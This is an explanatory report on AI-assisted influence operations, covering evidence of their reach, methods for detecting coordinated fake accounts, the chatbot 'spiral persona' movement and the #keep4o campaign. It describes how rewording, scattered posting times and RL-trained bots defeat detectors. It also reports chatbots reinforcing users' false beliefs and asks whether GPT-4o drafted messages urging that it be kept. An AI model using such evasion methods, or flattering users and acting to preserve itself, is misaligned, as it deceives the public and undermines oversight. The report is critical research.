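Reports of AI campaigns often treat producing more or better propaganda as if it were the same as persuading people. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026), who studies online propaganda, accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns but thinks it remains uncertain whether those campaigns change public opinion. One of her examples is a former editor at a Russian state outlet who used Anthropic's Claude to produce large numbers of articles, but the number of articles doesn't show whether they changed readers' opinions.

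There is good evidence that AI helps propagandists produce more. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied a propaganda site with ties to Russia before and after it adopted AI. Afterward, the site published more and covered a wider range of subjects, and people in a survey experiment found the newer articles about as persuasive as the old ones. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025) also found that AI had made production faster and larger in scale.

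Persuasion requires an audience, and AI helps much less with finding one. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, said in 2024 that operators can generate content but will struggle unless they can put it in front of people in a credible way (Michigan Public, 2024). AI has since become far more persuasive in conversation, but operators still have to reach people. A swarm might solve part of this problem by winning followers one community at a time, though none of the operations disclosed in 2026 has shown that this works on a large scale.

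### Whether low reach means that operations fail

The best-known evidence that operations fail comes from the 2016 US election. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) surveyed about 1,500 American Twitter users several times during the election year and identified which posts from Russian accounts they could have seen. 1% of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure. Those who saw the most were mainly strong Republicans, so the posts could do little to increase their support for Donald Trump. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

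The study doesn't show that Russian interference had no effect. It covered one platform and left out the emails that Russian intelligence stole and leaked. It didn't randomly assign who saw the posts, and its survey could have been too small to detect a small effect. Schroeder and colleagues add that the operation aimed to spread distrust as well, and that human operators faced limits on cost and speed that AI can remove.

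*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues more broadly that laboratory results on AI persuasion don't carry over to ordinary life. Every campaign and intelligence agency can now use AI that out-persuades experts, so if the results did carry over, there should be signs of it by now. This is a strong argument against very large effects, but a weaker one against a shift of one point, which almost nobody has the data to detect.

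An operation can also succeed without persuading anyone. The Russian campaign Storm-1516 spreads fabricated stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) describes research that followed these stories through social media and into Google searches. Jackson and Hendrix say Russian operations now aim to change what people talk about and rarely try to change what they believe. A survey of opinions about Zelensky could miss that effect.

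Another possible explanation for low reach is that investigators catch only the failed operations. This has some merit, because careless operators are easier to catch and OpenAI can see only those who use its models. The United States has also cut back its efforts to find foreign operations. *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* (DiResta, 2026) describes the closure of the State Department's centre for this work. The Zurich experiment shows that fake accounts can escape detection. Reddit had removed some of the accounts, but the forum's moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them.

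But an operation that is easy to catch can still reach many people. OpenAI caught Dark Clark after it had spread further than any operation the company had disrupted before. Wide reach should also make an operation easier to catch, because more people see it and can check its claims, so investigators probably miss small, careful operations more often than large ones. If a hidden operation shifted national opinion by ten points, the change would show up in polls even if nobody knew the cause, but a shift of half a point might not.

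Two independent searches would give a rough idea of how many operations investigators miss. Suppose social media companies found 40 operations in a year, AI companies found 30, and 20 were on both lists. The AI companies would have found half of the 40 that the social media companies found. If they also found half of all operations, there were about 60 in total. The two lists cover 50 different operations, so about 10 would be on neither list. The true number would be higher if the best-hidden operations evade everyone. The searches would also have to be separate, which isn't always the case. Meta, for example, acted against the Burke Institute's network after OpenAI shared what it had found.

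## How coordinated fake accounts are detected

A single fake account can look ordinary, especially if an AI has been writing its posts for months. Investigators therefore compare accounts and look for groups whose members behave more alike than independent people would. But members of genuine movements also behave alike, since they share the same links and slogans on the same days.

### The standard method

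*Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) describes a general method that many researchers have since adapted. It has five steps, including a statistical check that others added later.

1. Investigators collect *traces* of what each account did, such as the links it shared, its wording, its posting times or its changes of username.
2. They score how similar each pair of accounts is.
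3. They compare each score with what independent users would produce.
4. They link the improbable pairs into a network, where accounts with the same operator tend to form a cluster.
5. They read the posts and profiles in each cluster to work out what the accounts are doing.

Pacheco and colleagues describe one case in which six Twitter accounts passed seven usernames among themselves, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt. The accounts posed as political fundraisers and tried to take money from both sides. They were unlikely to be independent because they swapped names with each other, whereas a single account changing its name would have been weak evidence of coordination.

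For the second step, a rare link should count for more than a popular one. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, use a common formula for this:

> weight of a link = times the account shared it × ln(1 + number of accounts ÷ number that shared the link)
>
> similarity of A and B = sum over all links of (A's weight × B's weight) ÷ (A's length × B's length)

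Here *ln* is the natural logarithm, and an account's length is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The score runs from 0, when two accounts have no links in common, to 1, when they share the same links in the same proportions.

Suppose that, out of 1,000 accounts, 500 shared each of two news stories and only five shared each of two obscure web pages. Each story then has a weight of 1.10, and each page has a weight of 5.30. Ann, Ben and Cat each shared one story and one page, once. Ann and Ben shared the same page but different stories, so their similarity is 5.30² ÷ (1.10² + 5.30²), or 0.96. Ann and Cat also have one link in common, but it is a news story, so their similarity is only 0.04.

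Very active accounts can have a high similarity score without coordinating, because they share so many items that they overlap by chance. Silva and colleagues estimate how much overlap to expect by shuffling the items among accounts, while roughly preserving each account's activity and each item's popularity. In data from a Cuban operation, two pairs of accounts both had a similarity of about 0.74 in the hashtags they used. Chance would produce that score less than 1% of the time for the less active pair, but more than 90% of the time for the more active pair.

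The researchers tested the method on nine operations that platforms had already identified. They measured the chance that it would rank a random fake account as more suspicious than a random genuine one, called the *AUC*. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The best version averaged about 0.75, scoring 1.00 on a Venezuelan operation and 0.34, worse than guessing, on an Iranian one. It could rank only about half of the known fake accounts, because the rest had shared too few items to compare.

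The final step needs human judgement because coordination is often legitimate. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) notes that researchers have been much better at finding coordination than at telling authentic groups from inauthentic ones, or harmless groups from harmful ones. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) kept only the strongest connections and then checked by hand for repeated usernames, shared profile pictures and links to the same suspicious websites.

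### What AI accounts can hide

Many operators still make little effort to hide. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) describes 734,173 Chinese-language accounts on X that stood out because they repeated identical or nearly identical text. They published 495 million coordinated posts in about two years. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) also describes campaigns that relied on copied text and concentrated retweeting.

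An operator with a language model can remove those traces at almost no cost. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested how much difference this makes. They added AI-written channels to real posts from up to 195 public Telegram channels that covered the wars in Gaza and Iran in 2025. Each invented channel published ten ordinary posts a day as cover, plus posts that pushed a fictional story. The researchers knew exactly which channels were fake, which investigators of real operations almost never do.

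| What the detector compares | Easier campaign | AUC | Harder campaign | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Copies one text | 1.00 | Rewords every post | 0.36–0.53 |
| Posting times | Posts within five minutes | 0.95–0.97 | Spreads posts over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
| Shared links | Includes the same link | 1.00 | Leaves the link out | No useful signal |
| Similar wording | Rewords a story with distinctive names | 0.86–0.93 | Makes vague claims without such names | 0.74–0.80 |
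| Similar meaning | Pushes its story four times a day | 1.00 | Pushes a vague story once a day | 0.87–0.94 |

Comparing meaning works best because a campaign can change its words more easily than its message. The detector even matched posts in Russian with posts in English. But the scores in the last row overstate the detector's accuracy. When a campaign pushed its story only once a day, at most one of the ten channels ranked most suspicious was fake. The others were genuine channels that resembled each other even more, often because they relayed the same news agencies.

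Accounts that post less often normally reach fewer people, but AI makes it cheap to compensate by running more of them. Twenty accounts that each post a story once a day produce as many posts as five that each post it four times a day. However, the operator would still have to build an audience for all twenty.

*Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) suggests tracking how an account's behaviour changes over time. This could reveal a gardening account that suddenly turns to politics, though people's interests change and some accounts change owners. Antonakaki and Ioannidis also recommend looking at who influences whom. Platforms can check whether supposedly unconnected accounts use the same devices, phone numbers or payment cards, which are harder to vary than wording.

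Detection may get harder as genuine users write more with AI. The researchers also put their fake channels inside a simulation in which AI wrote the posts of 100 channels standing in for genuine ones, while 20 official and state-media channels kept their real posts. Every detector failed, largely because the 100 simulated channels were about 40 times more alike in meaning than real ones. Some simulated channels repeated the campaign's story, and the detector flagged several of them as members of the campaign. A detector could likewise mistake real people whom a campaign has persuaded for members of it.

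### Tests on AI-run accounts

Another approach is to look for AI-written text. Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, trained detectors on AI imitations of real Reddit and Telegram users. One detector had an AUC of 0.96 on individual posts from the same dataset but only 0.72 on posts by AI-run accounts found on Twitter. Averaging its results over each account's posts combined the weak evidence from each post and raised the AUC to 0.99. Using 20 posts per account was enough for about 0.97.

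The Twitter accounts were easier to find than a careful operator's would be, because their own posts exposed them. They also date from before AI text reached its current quality. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) reports 98.5% accuracy on the same collection, but for these reasons that result is weak evidence about today's bots. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) recommends testing detectors against genuine people who post as often as bots do, and on data newer than the training data. AI-written text doesn't prove that an account is fake, since people use AI to translate or tidy up their own posts.

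Detectors did much worse against bots that had learned to avoid detection. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) analysed a five-day experiment on a private social network with 225 human accounts and 80 bots. The bots' training rewarded them for spreading influence and penalised them when a detector suspended them.

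In an experiment with 80 bots, one existing detector found 60% of them, and 56% of the accounts it flagged were bots. Another flagged every account. Participants' combined reports found 51% of the bots and were right 67% of the time. An account with four separate reports had an 86% chance of being a bot, but nobody reported 38 of the bots. Combining reports with AI detectors worked better than either alone. Retraining the detectors on accounts from the experiment also helped, but a platform can retrain them this way only after it has identified part of a campaign.

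### Why most flagged accounts can be genuine

These results look better than they would on a large platform. When a detector flags every account, the share of flagged accounts that are bots equals the share of bots in the test. That share was 51% in La Gatta and colleagues' comparison, so about half of the accounts must have been bots. Fake accounts run by political operations are usually much rarer than that.

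Suppose 10,000 of a platform's 10 million accounts are fake. A detector catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 1% of genuine users. It finds 9,000 fakes, but 1% of 9,990,000 genuine users is 99,900 people. Only about 8% of the flagged accounts are fake:

> 9,000 ÷ (9,000 + 99,900) ≈ 8%

If the platform automatically removed every flagged account, it would remove 11 genuine users for each fake account. For nine in ten removals to be correct, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about one in 10,000 genuine users.

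If a second test had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first test's, using both would leave 8,100 fakes and 999 genuine users, so 89% of the remaining accounts would be fake. But the mistakes are often related. A devoted activist might share the same links and slogans as her friends and post at the same times, and so fail both tests.

A platform could instead have people review the flagged accounts. At five minutes each, 108,900 accounts would take about 9,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for five people. A large company can afford that, but five minutes may not be enough to identify a fake account with six months of ordinary posts. Reviewing whole clusters of accounts is more practical, because evidence such as a shared payment card can settle many cases at once.

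The errors may also fall mostly on one group. The 99,900 genuine users in the example could be scattered across the platform or make up most of a protest movement. Antonakaki and Ioannidis set each detector to catch 80% of the fake channels and counted its mistakes. For one quiet campaign, the detector that compares meaning wrongly flagged 30% of channels offering alternative views of geopolitics, 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. During the 2025 war between Israel and Iran, the one that compares wording wrongly flagged 62.5% of Israeli channels and 8% of Palestinian and Arab ones. There were only eight Israeli channels, so the percentages are rough, but they suggest that the choice of detector can determine which side is wrongly flagged more often.

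People are also quick to call their opponents fake. In October 2026, after Ukrainian drones hit data centres belonging to the Russian company Yandex, posts on X claimed that accounts supporting Donald Trump, Germany's AfD and Britain's Reform UK had gone quiet. Six of the posts drew 6.3 million views. *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations*, by the social network analysis company Graphika, explains that the most cited chart mainly measured the software that reads web pages for Yandex's search engine. AfD-related accounts published 40,365 posts that Sunday, 4% fewer than a week earlier, and their Sunday totals had recently varied by as much as 38%. These figures contradict the claim that the strikes had silenced a large share of the accounts, though they don't prove that every account is genuine.

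Because mistakes are so common, a detector's result is a better reason to investigate than to punish. Trokhymovych and colleagues say nobody should use their detector for automatic bans. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that platforms could give less weight to suspicious likes and shares when ranking posts, or let users hide posts with high suspicion scores. A genuine user flagged by mistake would then lose some of their audience instead of their account. Schroeder and colleagues also want companies to disclose when they flag an account and provide a way to correct false positives. Without disclosure, users might not know they had anything to appeal.

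### Who can see what

Investigators need different evidence to find a coordinated network, to identify who runs it, and to establish whether it changed anyone's mind. No single organisation has all of this evidence.

| Organisation | What it can see | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms | Logins, devices and all activity on their own service | Other platforms, and the prompts behind a post |
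| AI providers | Prompts and drafts from people who use their models | Models running elsewhere, and most of what happens after publication |
| Outside researchers | Public posts, sometimes across several platforms | Logins, prompts and private groups |
| Governments | Intelligence, and records that the law lets them demand | Much ordinary online activity |

Platforms have the best evidence of coordination but also a reason to overlook it. As Schroeder and colleagues point out, fake accounts can inflate the engagement figures that bring in advertising revenue.

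AI providers sometimes have better evidence about the operator than someone who sees only the finished posts. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes accounts that used ChatGPT to write comments and make cartoons criticising US technology policy. Their users wrote prompts in Simplified Chinese, connected through VPNs (services that hide a user's location) and had ChatGPT edit their work reports. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) also mentions requests for code to automate logins and manage replies on several platforms. OpenAI still called the accounts' Chinese origin "likely", which is sensible because an operator can choose a language to mislead investigators.

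AI providers choose which cases to publish, and outsiders usually can't check the prompts. Their reports are therefore good evidence that certain operations existed but poor evidence of how common such operations are. They are more useful when combined with other sources. In OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), the investigation of a group in Cambodia began with a lead from WhatsApp, and OpenAI later shared its findings with other companies and the authorities.

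When an operator runs an open model on his own computers, the model's provider gets no prompts and has no account to ban, so it can see almost nothing of the campaign. Antonakaki and Ioannidis wrote their whole test campaign with an open model, and the agent campaigns that the New York Times reported in September 2026 also used open models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators may use different models for different parts of their work. OpenAI could still detect an operator who writes posts with a downloaded model but asks ChatGPT to polish the reports to his boss. If he did everything on his own computers, detection would depend on platforms and governments.

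Governments can demand records and impose sanctions, but they often keep their evidence secret, and some run influence operations themselves. Schroeder and colleagues warn that a government could also use rules against manipulation to punish platforms selectively.

None of these organisations routinely measures a campaign's effects, because that requires a comparison with people who didn't see it. A platform that finds a network could remove its posts region by region over a week, in random order, and survey people in each region. This would leave some users exposed for a few extra days, but it would give much better evidence of the effects than a count of views.

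### Researchers' access to data

Outside researchers lost two of their main data sources when Twitter ended free research access to its data in 2023 and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts, in 2024. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, argues that demand for independent evidence has grown while the data have become harder to get.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to give researchers access to data. This requirement applies to services that at least 10% of the EU's population, about 45 million people, use each month. The European Commission can fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for breaking the Act (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). In August 2026 the Commission added Reddit to the list of platforms and ChatGPT to the list of search engines, which might also help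 people who audit chatbots.

Researchers' access to platform data has been slow. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, reports a talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German research institute, on the Act's two routes to data. Researchers ask the platform itself for public data, but platforms disagree about what counts as public. For non-public data, researchers must apply to a national regulator, usually Ireland's, with a separate application for each platform. By mid-September 2026, regulators had approved none of these applications.

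Non-public data matter most here because they could include the accounts a platform has already flagged. But researchers have to describe the data they want without knowing what the platform keeps, and the catalogues that platforms must publish are still superficial. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to meet its transparency and data-access duties and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE* (2026).

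### An observatory, provenance and proof of personhood

Schroeder and colleagues propose an "AI Influence Observatory" to bring the scattered evidence together. This network of universities, non-profit groups and international bodies would agree on standards of evidence and publish verified reports of incidents, which regulators could use to decide on penalties. Comparing their separate lists of detected operations would also help members estimate how many they had all missed.

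The proposal wouldn't by itself give the observatory power to obtain data, and platforms have been reluctant to share data even when the law requires it. A shared collection of evidence about political accounts would be a tempting target for hackers and governments. Schroeder and colleagues recommend collecting only limited data that preserves privacy, but the less detail the observatory receives, the harder it will be to check an accusation. A wrong report could do more damage than a rumour because it would have official authority. The observatory might also neglect countries and languages with few researchers, unless it paid for research on them.

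*Content provenance* is a record of where a file came from. A camera might add a digital signature to a photograph, and editing software might record later changes. This can help show whether a photograph is genuine or altered, but a signed photograph can still have a misleading caption. Provenance helps less with text, which anyone can retype, and an operator with an open model can leave the record out. The record might also identify someone who photographed police violence. If readers came to distrust unsigned files, people with older phones would lose credibility.

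*Proof of personhood* deals with fake crowds more directly. A trusted organisation checks once that someone is a real person and issues a digital credential. With suitable cryptography, the person can show a platform that they hold a valid credential without revealing their name. If each person could get only one credential per platform, an operator who wanted 10,000 verified accounts would need 10,000 people to lend, sell or lose theirs.

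Schroeder and colleagues consider stronger proof of origin and identity among the most promising ways to make mass manipulation expensive, but acknowledge the drawbacks. Millions of people online have no official identification, and checks based on faces or fingerprints create sensitive records. Rules that require real names would endanger dissidents and whistleblowers. They suggest letting verified people post anonymously and repeating the checks periodically, since criminals can hijack verified accounts. They also mention small subscription fees. At $1 a month, though, 1,000 accounts would cost an operator only $1,000 a month, which any government could pay, while the fee might keep poorer users out.

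A platform could make the credential optional and show how many of a post's likes came from verified people. That would exclude fewer users, although those without a credential would still count for less. It also wouldn't stop a real person from posting whatever an AI wrote for them, or expose a front organisation like the one in Latin America, whose staff were real people who didn't know who employed them.

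## How online movements lead people into harm

Removing fake accounts doesn't stop real people from organising around a false belief. Members of such a movement can also do things that fake accounts can't, such as refusing vaccines or giving up money or other interests, and some end up worse off by their own standards.

### From believing to joining

People often join a movement before they fully accept its ideas. The sociologist Ziad Munson interviewed American anti-abortion activists and found that many were indifferent to the issue or supported abortion rights when they first took part. They usually joined because someone they knew was involved, and their convictions grew afterwards.

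Recruitment online can work the same way, although the contact may be a chatbot or a stranger in a forum. The newcomer gets attention and soon identifies as one of the people who understand. Criticism of the movement's claims can then feel personal. Shared tasks strengthen the tie, because members want their effort to have been worthwhile and their colleagues would notice if they stopped.

Members spend less time with people who disagree and may learn to treat outside critics as enemies. They then stop hearing corrections or stop taking them seriously. Leaving also becomes harder, because someone who leaves may lose friends and status and has to admit to having been wrong. Members with doubts may therefore keep quiet, which makes the group look more united than it is.

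Churches, trade unions and football clubs do much of this too, usually without harming anyone. The process becomes dangerous when a movement's central belief is false and acting on it does damage.

An outsider such as a government can run a movement entirely through accounts it controls, or amplify a real movement by adding posts and followers. Other movements grow with no outside help. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what would happen if the outsider stopped. A movement made of fake accounts would disappear, while an amplified one would carry on, perhaps at a smaller size. Counting the fake accounts isn't enough, because one may matter a great deal in one crowd while hundreds may achieve nothing in another.

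### How one participant can tip a crowd

The sociologist Mark Granovetter explained this sensitivity in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). A person's *threshold* is the number of people who must already have joined before that person will join. Someone with a threshold of 0 starts alone, and someone with a threshold of 10 waits until ten others have joined.

Suppose each of 100 people will join a movement once a certain number of others have joined, and these thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 joins first, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, and those two are enough for the person with threshold 2. This continues until all 100 have joined.

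If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still start, but nobody would follow, because everyone else would be waiting for at least two participants. Granovetter pointed out that a newspaper would probably describe the original crowd as radicals and the changed one as respectable citizens watching one troublemaker, although the two crowds are almost identical.

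Adding one fake participant to the second crowd restarts the chain. People now see two participants, so the two people with a threshold of 2 join. That makes three real participants, enough for the person with a threshold of 3, and everyone else follows.

| Thresholds | Fake participants | Real people who join |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 … 99 | 0 | 100 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3 … 99 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3 … 99 | 1 | 100 |

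The fake participant is needed only until the two people with a threshold of 2 have joined. If a platform deleted the fake account an hour later, the crowd would keep growing.

The example is this sensitive because almost every threshold belongs to only one person, so one missing threshold stops the crowd from growing. It also assumes that everyone sees the exact total, gives a stranger as much weight as a friend and can't recognise a fake, that thresholds never change, and that nobody leaves after joining. Real crowds are rarely this sensitive. If three people are willing to start and nobody else will join until they see 40 participants, one fake participant changes nothing, and an operator would need 37 fakes to get the others to join. If 30 people are willing to start, changing one person's threshold from 1 to 2 makes no difference either.

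The model shows that a tiny operation can matter, but not how often one does. All 100 people were already willing to take part under some conditions. The fake participant misled them about how many others had joined, a small case of synthetic consensus, but didn't give them a new aim.

### Misleading content and plans to vaccinate

Vaccine refusal is the best-measured way shared beliefs can lead people into harm, because health authorities count vaccinations, cases and deaths. But experiments on misleading posts mostly measure only whether people say they intend to get vaccinated.

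A single post seems to have little effect on what people intend to do. *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions* (de Saint Laurent, Murphy and colleagues, 2022) reports three experiments on COVID-19 vaccination, in which seeing one true or false item did not significantly change people's willingness to get the vaccine. In a randomised trial by Loomba and colleagues, seeing five posts containing false claims lowered the share of people who would "definitely" get vaccinated by about 6 percentage points in both the UK and the US. An American Psychological Association statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, reviews this trial with others and concludes that the average effect on intentions is small.

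An effect of that size could still matter if most of a country saw the posts. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated how much of this content people saw during the US vaccine rollout in early 2021. They first ran experiments with 18,725 people to measure how a sample of headlines changed intentions to get vaccinated. They then used ratings by ordinary people and machine learning to predict the effect of 13,206 links shared on Facebook, and combined each prediction with the number of people who had seen the link.

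Unflagged content that encouraged doubt about vaccines had 46 times the total effect of posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false, according to MIT Sloan (2024). The flagged posts were more persuasive per view, but far fewer people saw them. Much of the unflagged content was accurate, such as a news story about a healthy person who died after a vaccination. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* contrasts this story with a false post about microchips. Readers of the news story may come away thinking that such deaths are common.

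The researchers estimated that the unflagged content lowered the intention to vaccinate by 2.28 percentage points per US Facebook user. Across about 233 million users, that is equivalent to 5.3 million people changing their plans. Not all of them would have acted on those plans, and an exploratory calculation put the number of missed vaccinations at up to 3 million. That figure is based on answers people gave just after seeing a headline, not on a direct count, and some may have changed their minds again before their appointment. Converting it into a number of deaths would require knowing how old the people were and whether they later caught the virus.

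### Disease after a fall in vaccination

Outbreaks show real harm, but it is harder to work out how much of it online content caused. In Samoa in 2018, two children died because nurses had mixed measles vaccine with a muscle relaxant instead of water. *What Arguments against COVID-19 Vaccines Run on Facebook in Poland* recounts in its introduction that anti-vaccine campaigners then became more active on Facebook. Measles vaccination coverage fell to 31%. An outbreak the following year caused more than 5,000 cases and 83 deaths in a population of 200,000. The same death rate in the United States would mean about 140,000 deaths.

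The campaigners can't be blamed for all 83 deaths. The government had suspended measles vaccination for months after the nurses' mistake, so many parents had no chance to accept or refuse it. Some parents would also have hesitated after two real deaths, even without Facebook.

In the Philippines, as in Samoa, a vaccine panic began with a true and alarming fact. In 2015 the country was among the ten with the most confidence in vaccines. Two years later, the maker of a new dengue vaccine announced that the vaccine could raise the risk of severe dengue in people who had never had the disease. Health workers had already given it to many schoolchildren. Politicians and the media, including social media, made the scare worse. *Medical knowledge, political tension, and social relevance* reports that vaccination rates for other diseases then fell sharply, and outbreaks of measles and polio followed.

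A 2025 measles outbreak in West Texas included 762 confirmed cases and killed two unvaccinated children, according to the state's health department. The deaths are strong evidence that refusing vaccines can be fatal, but they don't show how many parents refused them because of something they read online.

### The US military's campaign against a Chinese vaccine

*Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024), a Reuters investigation republished by Interaksyon, reports that the US military began a secret campaign to damage China's standing in the Philippines in the spring of 2020, while the country was still recovering from the dengue scare. Fake accounts posing as Filipinos attacked Chinese masks, test kits and later the Sinovac vaccine. Reuters found at least 300 of them on X. In Central Asia and the Middle East, related accounts played on fears that Chinese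 vaccines contained pork gelatin. Sinovac said its vaccine contained no pork products, and many Islamic authorities said a vaccine containing them would be permissible anyway.

At least six senior US diplomats objected to the military's secret anti-vaccine propaganda campaign, but the military went ahead. Detection didn't stop it either. Facebook's staff easily identified the accounts in summer 2020 and warned the Pentagon, which promised to stop spreading COVID-related propaganda, but the campaign continued until mid-2021, after the Biden White House had banned it. In 2024 the Pentagon conceded to the Philippine government that it had made "some missteps" in its COVID messaging, according to The Star's *US admits to Philippines it made ‘missteps’ in secret anti-vax propaganda effort* (2024).

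By June 2021, only 2.1 million of 114 million Filipinos were fully vaccinated, and almost 24,000 had died of COVID-19. Neither figure measures the campaign's effect, because vaccine supplies were also limited and distrust was already widespread. Reuters could not determine how many people saw the posts or whether any died because of them. Together, the accounts had tens of thousands of followers. Even 50,000 real Filipino followers would have been only 0.04% of the population, though people may have shared the posts more widely. A campaign that persuaded only a few thousand people could still have caused some deaths.

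*Interrogating COVID-19 vaccine intent in the Philippines* reports a survey of nearly 7,200 people in January 2021. It found that 85% had little or no confidence in a vaccine made in China, 66% distrusted one made in Russia, and 83% were confident in one from the United States or Europe. The propaganda campaign may not explain the 19-point gap between the Chinese and Russian vaccines, because Filipinos had other reasons to distrust China, including a territorial dispute at sea. The survey also took place after months of propaganda, so it didn't measure what people thought beforehand. It was open to anyone online, and most answers came from around Manila.

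The campaign is good evidence that a government was willing to encourage strangers to refuse protection from a deadly disease. It is much weaker evidence that fake accounts can make people refuse protection when they have no reason for distrust, because the accounts were amplifying a fear Filipinos already had.

### Chatbot characters and their followers

In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez describes a movement with no known organiser. While looking into reports of people losing touch with reality after long chats with AI, Lopez searched Reddit by hand and found many users posting on behalf of chatbot characters. The characters claimed to be self-aware and often treated a spiral as an almost religious symbol, so Lopez called them "spiral personas".

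According to Lopez, in 2025 users of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, began to report that their chatbot had "awakened". There were almost no such cases before January, and the number rose sharply in early April. Typically, a user introduced the chatbot's new character on Reddit, and posts about it gradually replaced posts about the user's earlier interests. Some users then spread prompts that brought out similar characters, saved descriptions so that a character could reappear in another model, founded online communities and campaigned for AI rights. Around June and July, AI wrote almost everything that some accounts posted. Activity fell in August. Lopez arranged these stages by month partly to make the story easier to follow, and individual cases varied.

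Lopez believes that GPT-4o started the vast majority of cases, while most other large models could keep a character going once a user had moved it to them. The timing suggests that an update to GPT-4o on 27 March 2025 set off the rise in cases. A feature that let ChatGPT remember past conversations probably contributed, but it came out on 10 April, after the rise had begun. OpenAI's widely criticized update that made ChatGPT flatter users came even later.

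GPT-4o's role is plausible but uncertain. Lopez cites an estimate that it handled 65% of ChatGPT queries, so most of the ChatGPT cases would have started with it even if it had been no riskier than other models. Comparing the models fairly would require the number of cases per million conversations with each, which only the companies could calculate.

The sample has larger problems. One person chose and judged the cases, mostly from public posts, with few complete conversations available. People who want to spread their chatbot's character are the easiest to find, and those who keep it private don't appear at all, so the accounts can't show how common the behaviour is among ChatGPT's users. The accounts also aren't independent. *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* (2026) points out that users copied from each other and that the models learned from much of the same text, so similar language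 in a hundred accounts is much weaker evidence than it seems.

Lopez reported in a later update, CivAI's *Parasitic AI* (2026), that about 30% of cases led to projects, and that about half of the tracked accounts had stopped posting about spirals since OpenAI removed GPT-4o on 7 August 2025. The removal may have contributed, but OpenAI restored the model for paying customers within days, and people drop online interests for many reasons. Comparing these accounts with similar ones devoted to another new hobby would help show whether the removal had an effect.

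How much harm the movement did is also unclear. Lopez classified most cases as harmful, mainly because the characters reinforced false beliefs, but called many others fairly benign. False beliefs alone don't show that someone is worse off, but some users later expressed regret. One apologised publicly for earlier posts and blamed a chatbot for inducing psychosis. Outside correction still worked for another user, who had believed for six months that an AI might be conscious and stopped after replies from a different company's newer model challenged the story.

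### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o. OpenAI (2026) later said that some subscribers had wanted more time to adapt their work and preferred the older model's warmth. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The campaign was still going in October 2026, when one supporter proposed that OpenAI publish the model so people could run it themselves, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026).

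Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. Demands for rights or choice appeared in 52% of posts that described the change as something OpenAI had "forced" on people, compared with 15% of posts with little or no language about losing a choice. Only 31 posts were in the first group, so the difference is suggestive at best. Lai argues that users who saw the companion as inseparable from OpenAI's model could not imagine taking it to another company, which left protest as their only option.

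The campaign was small for its effect. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts over eight months from only 6,270 accounts. A few thousand customers who are angry enough can get a company to reverse a decision, even if most of the others don't mind it.

Some observers treat the attachment itself as a danger. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. The paper interprets the protest as grief rather than a rational judgement that the replacement was worse. That seems too simple, because Wu found that among posts that gave a reason, 37% mentioned trust or the relationship, but 29% mentioned users' rights and 28% the lack of an equivalent alternative. Customers who campaign for a product they like aren't necessarily acting against their interests.

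CivAI reports that an OpenAI employee said many messages asking for GPT-4o's return were clearly written by GPT-4o itself. People who rely on a chatbot for writing would naturally use it to write a complaint, so this doesn't show that the model started the campaign or was trying to preserve itself. Lopez doesn't rule out that the spiral personas acted deliberately, but thinks the pattern more likely emerged without a plan.

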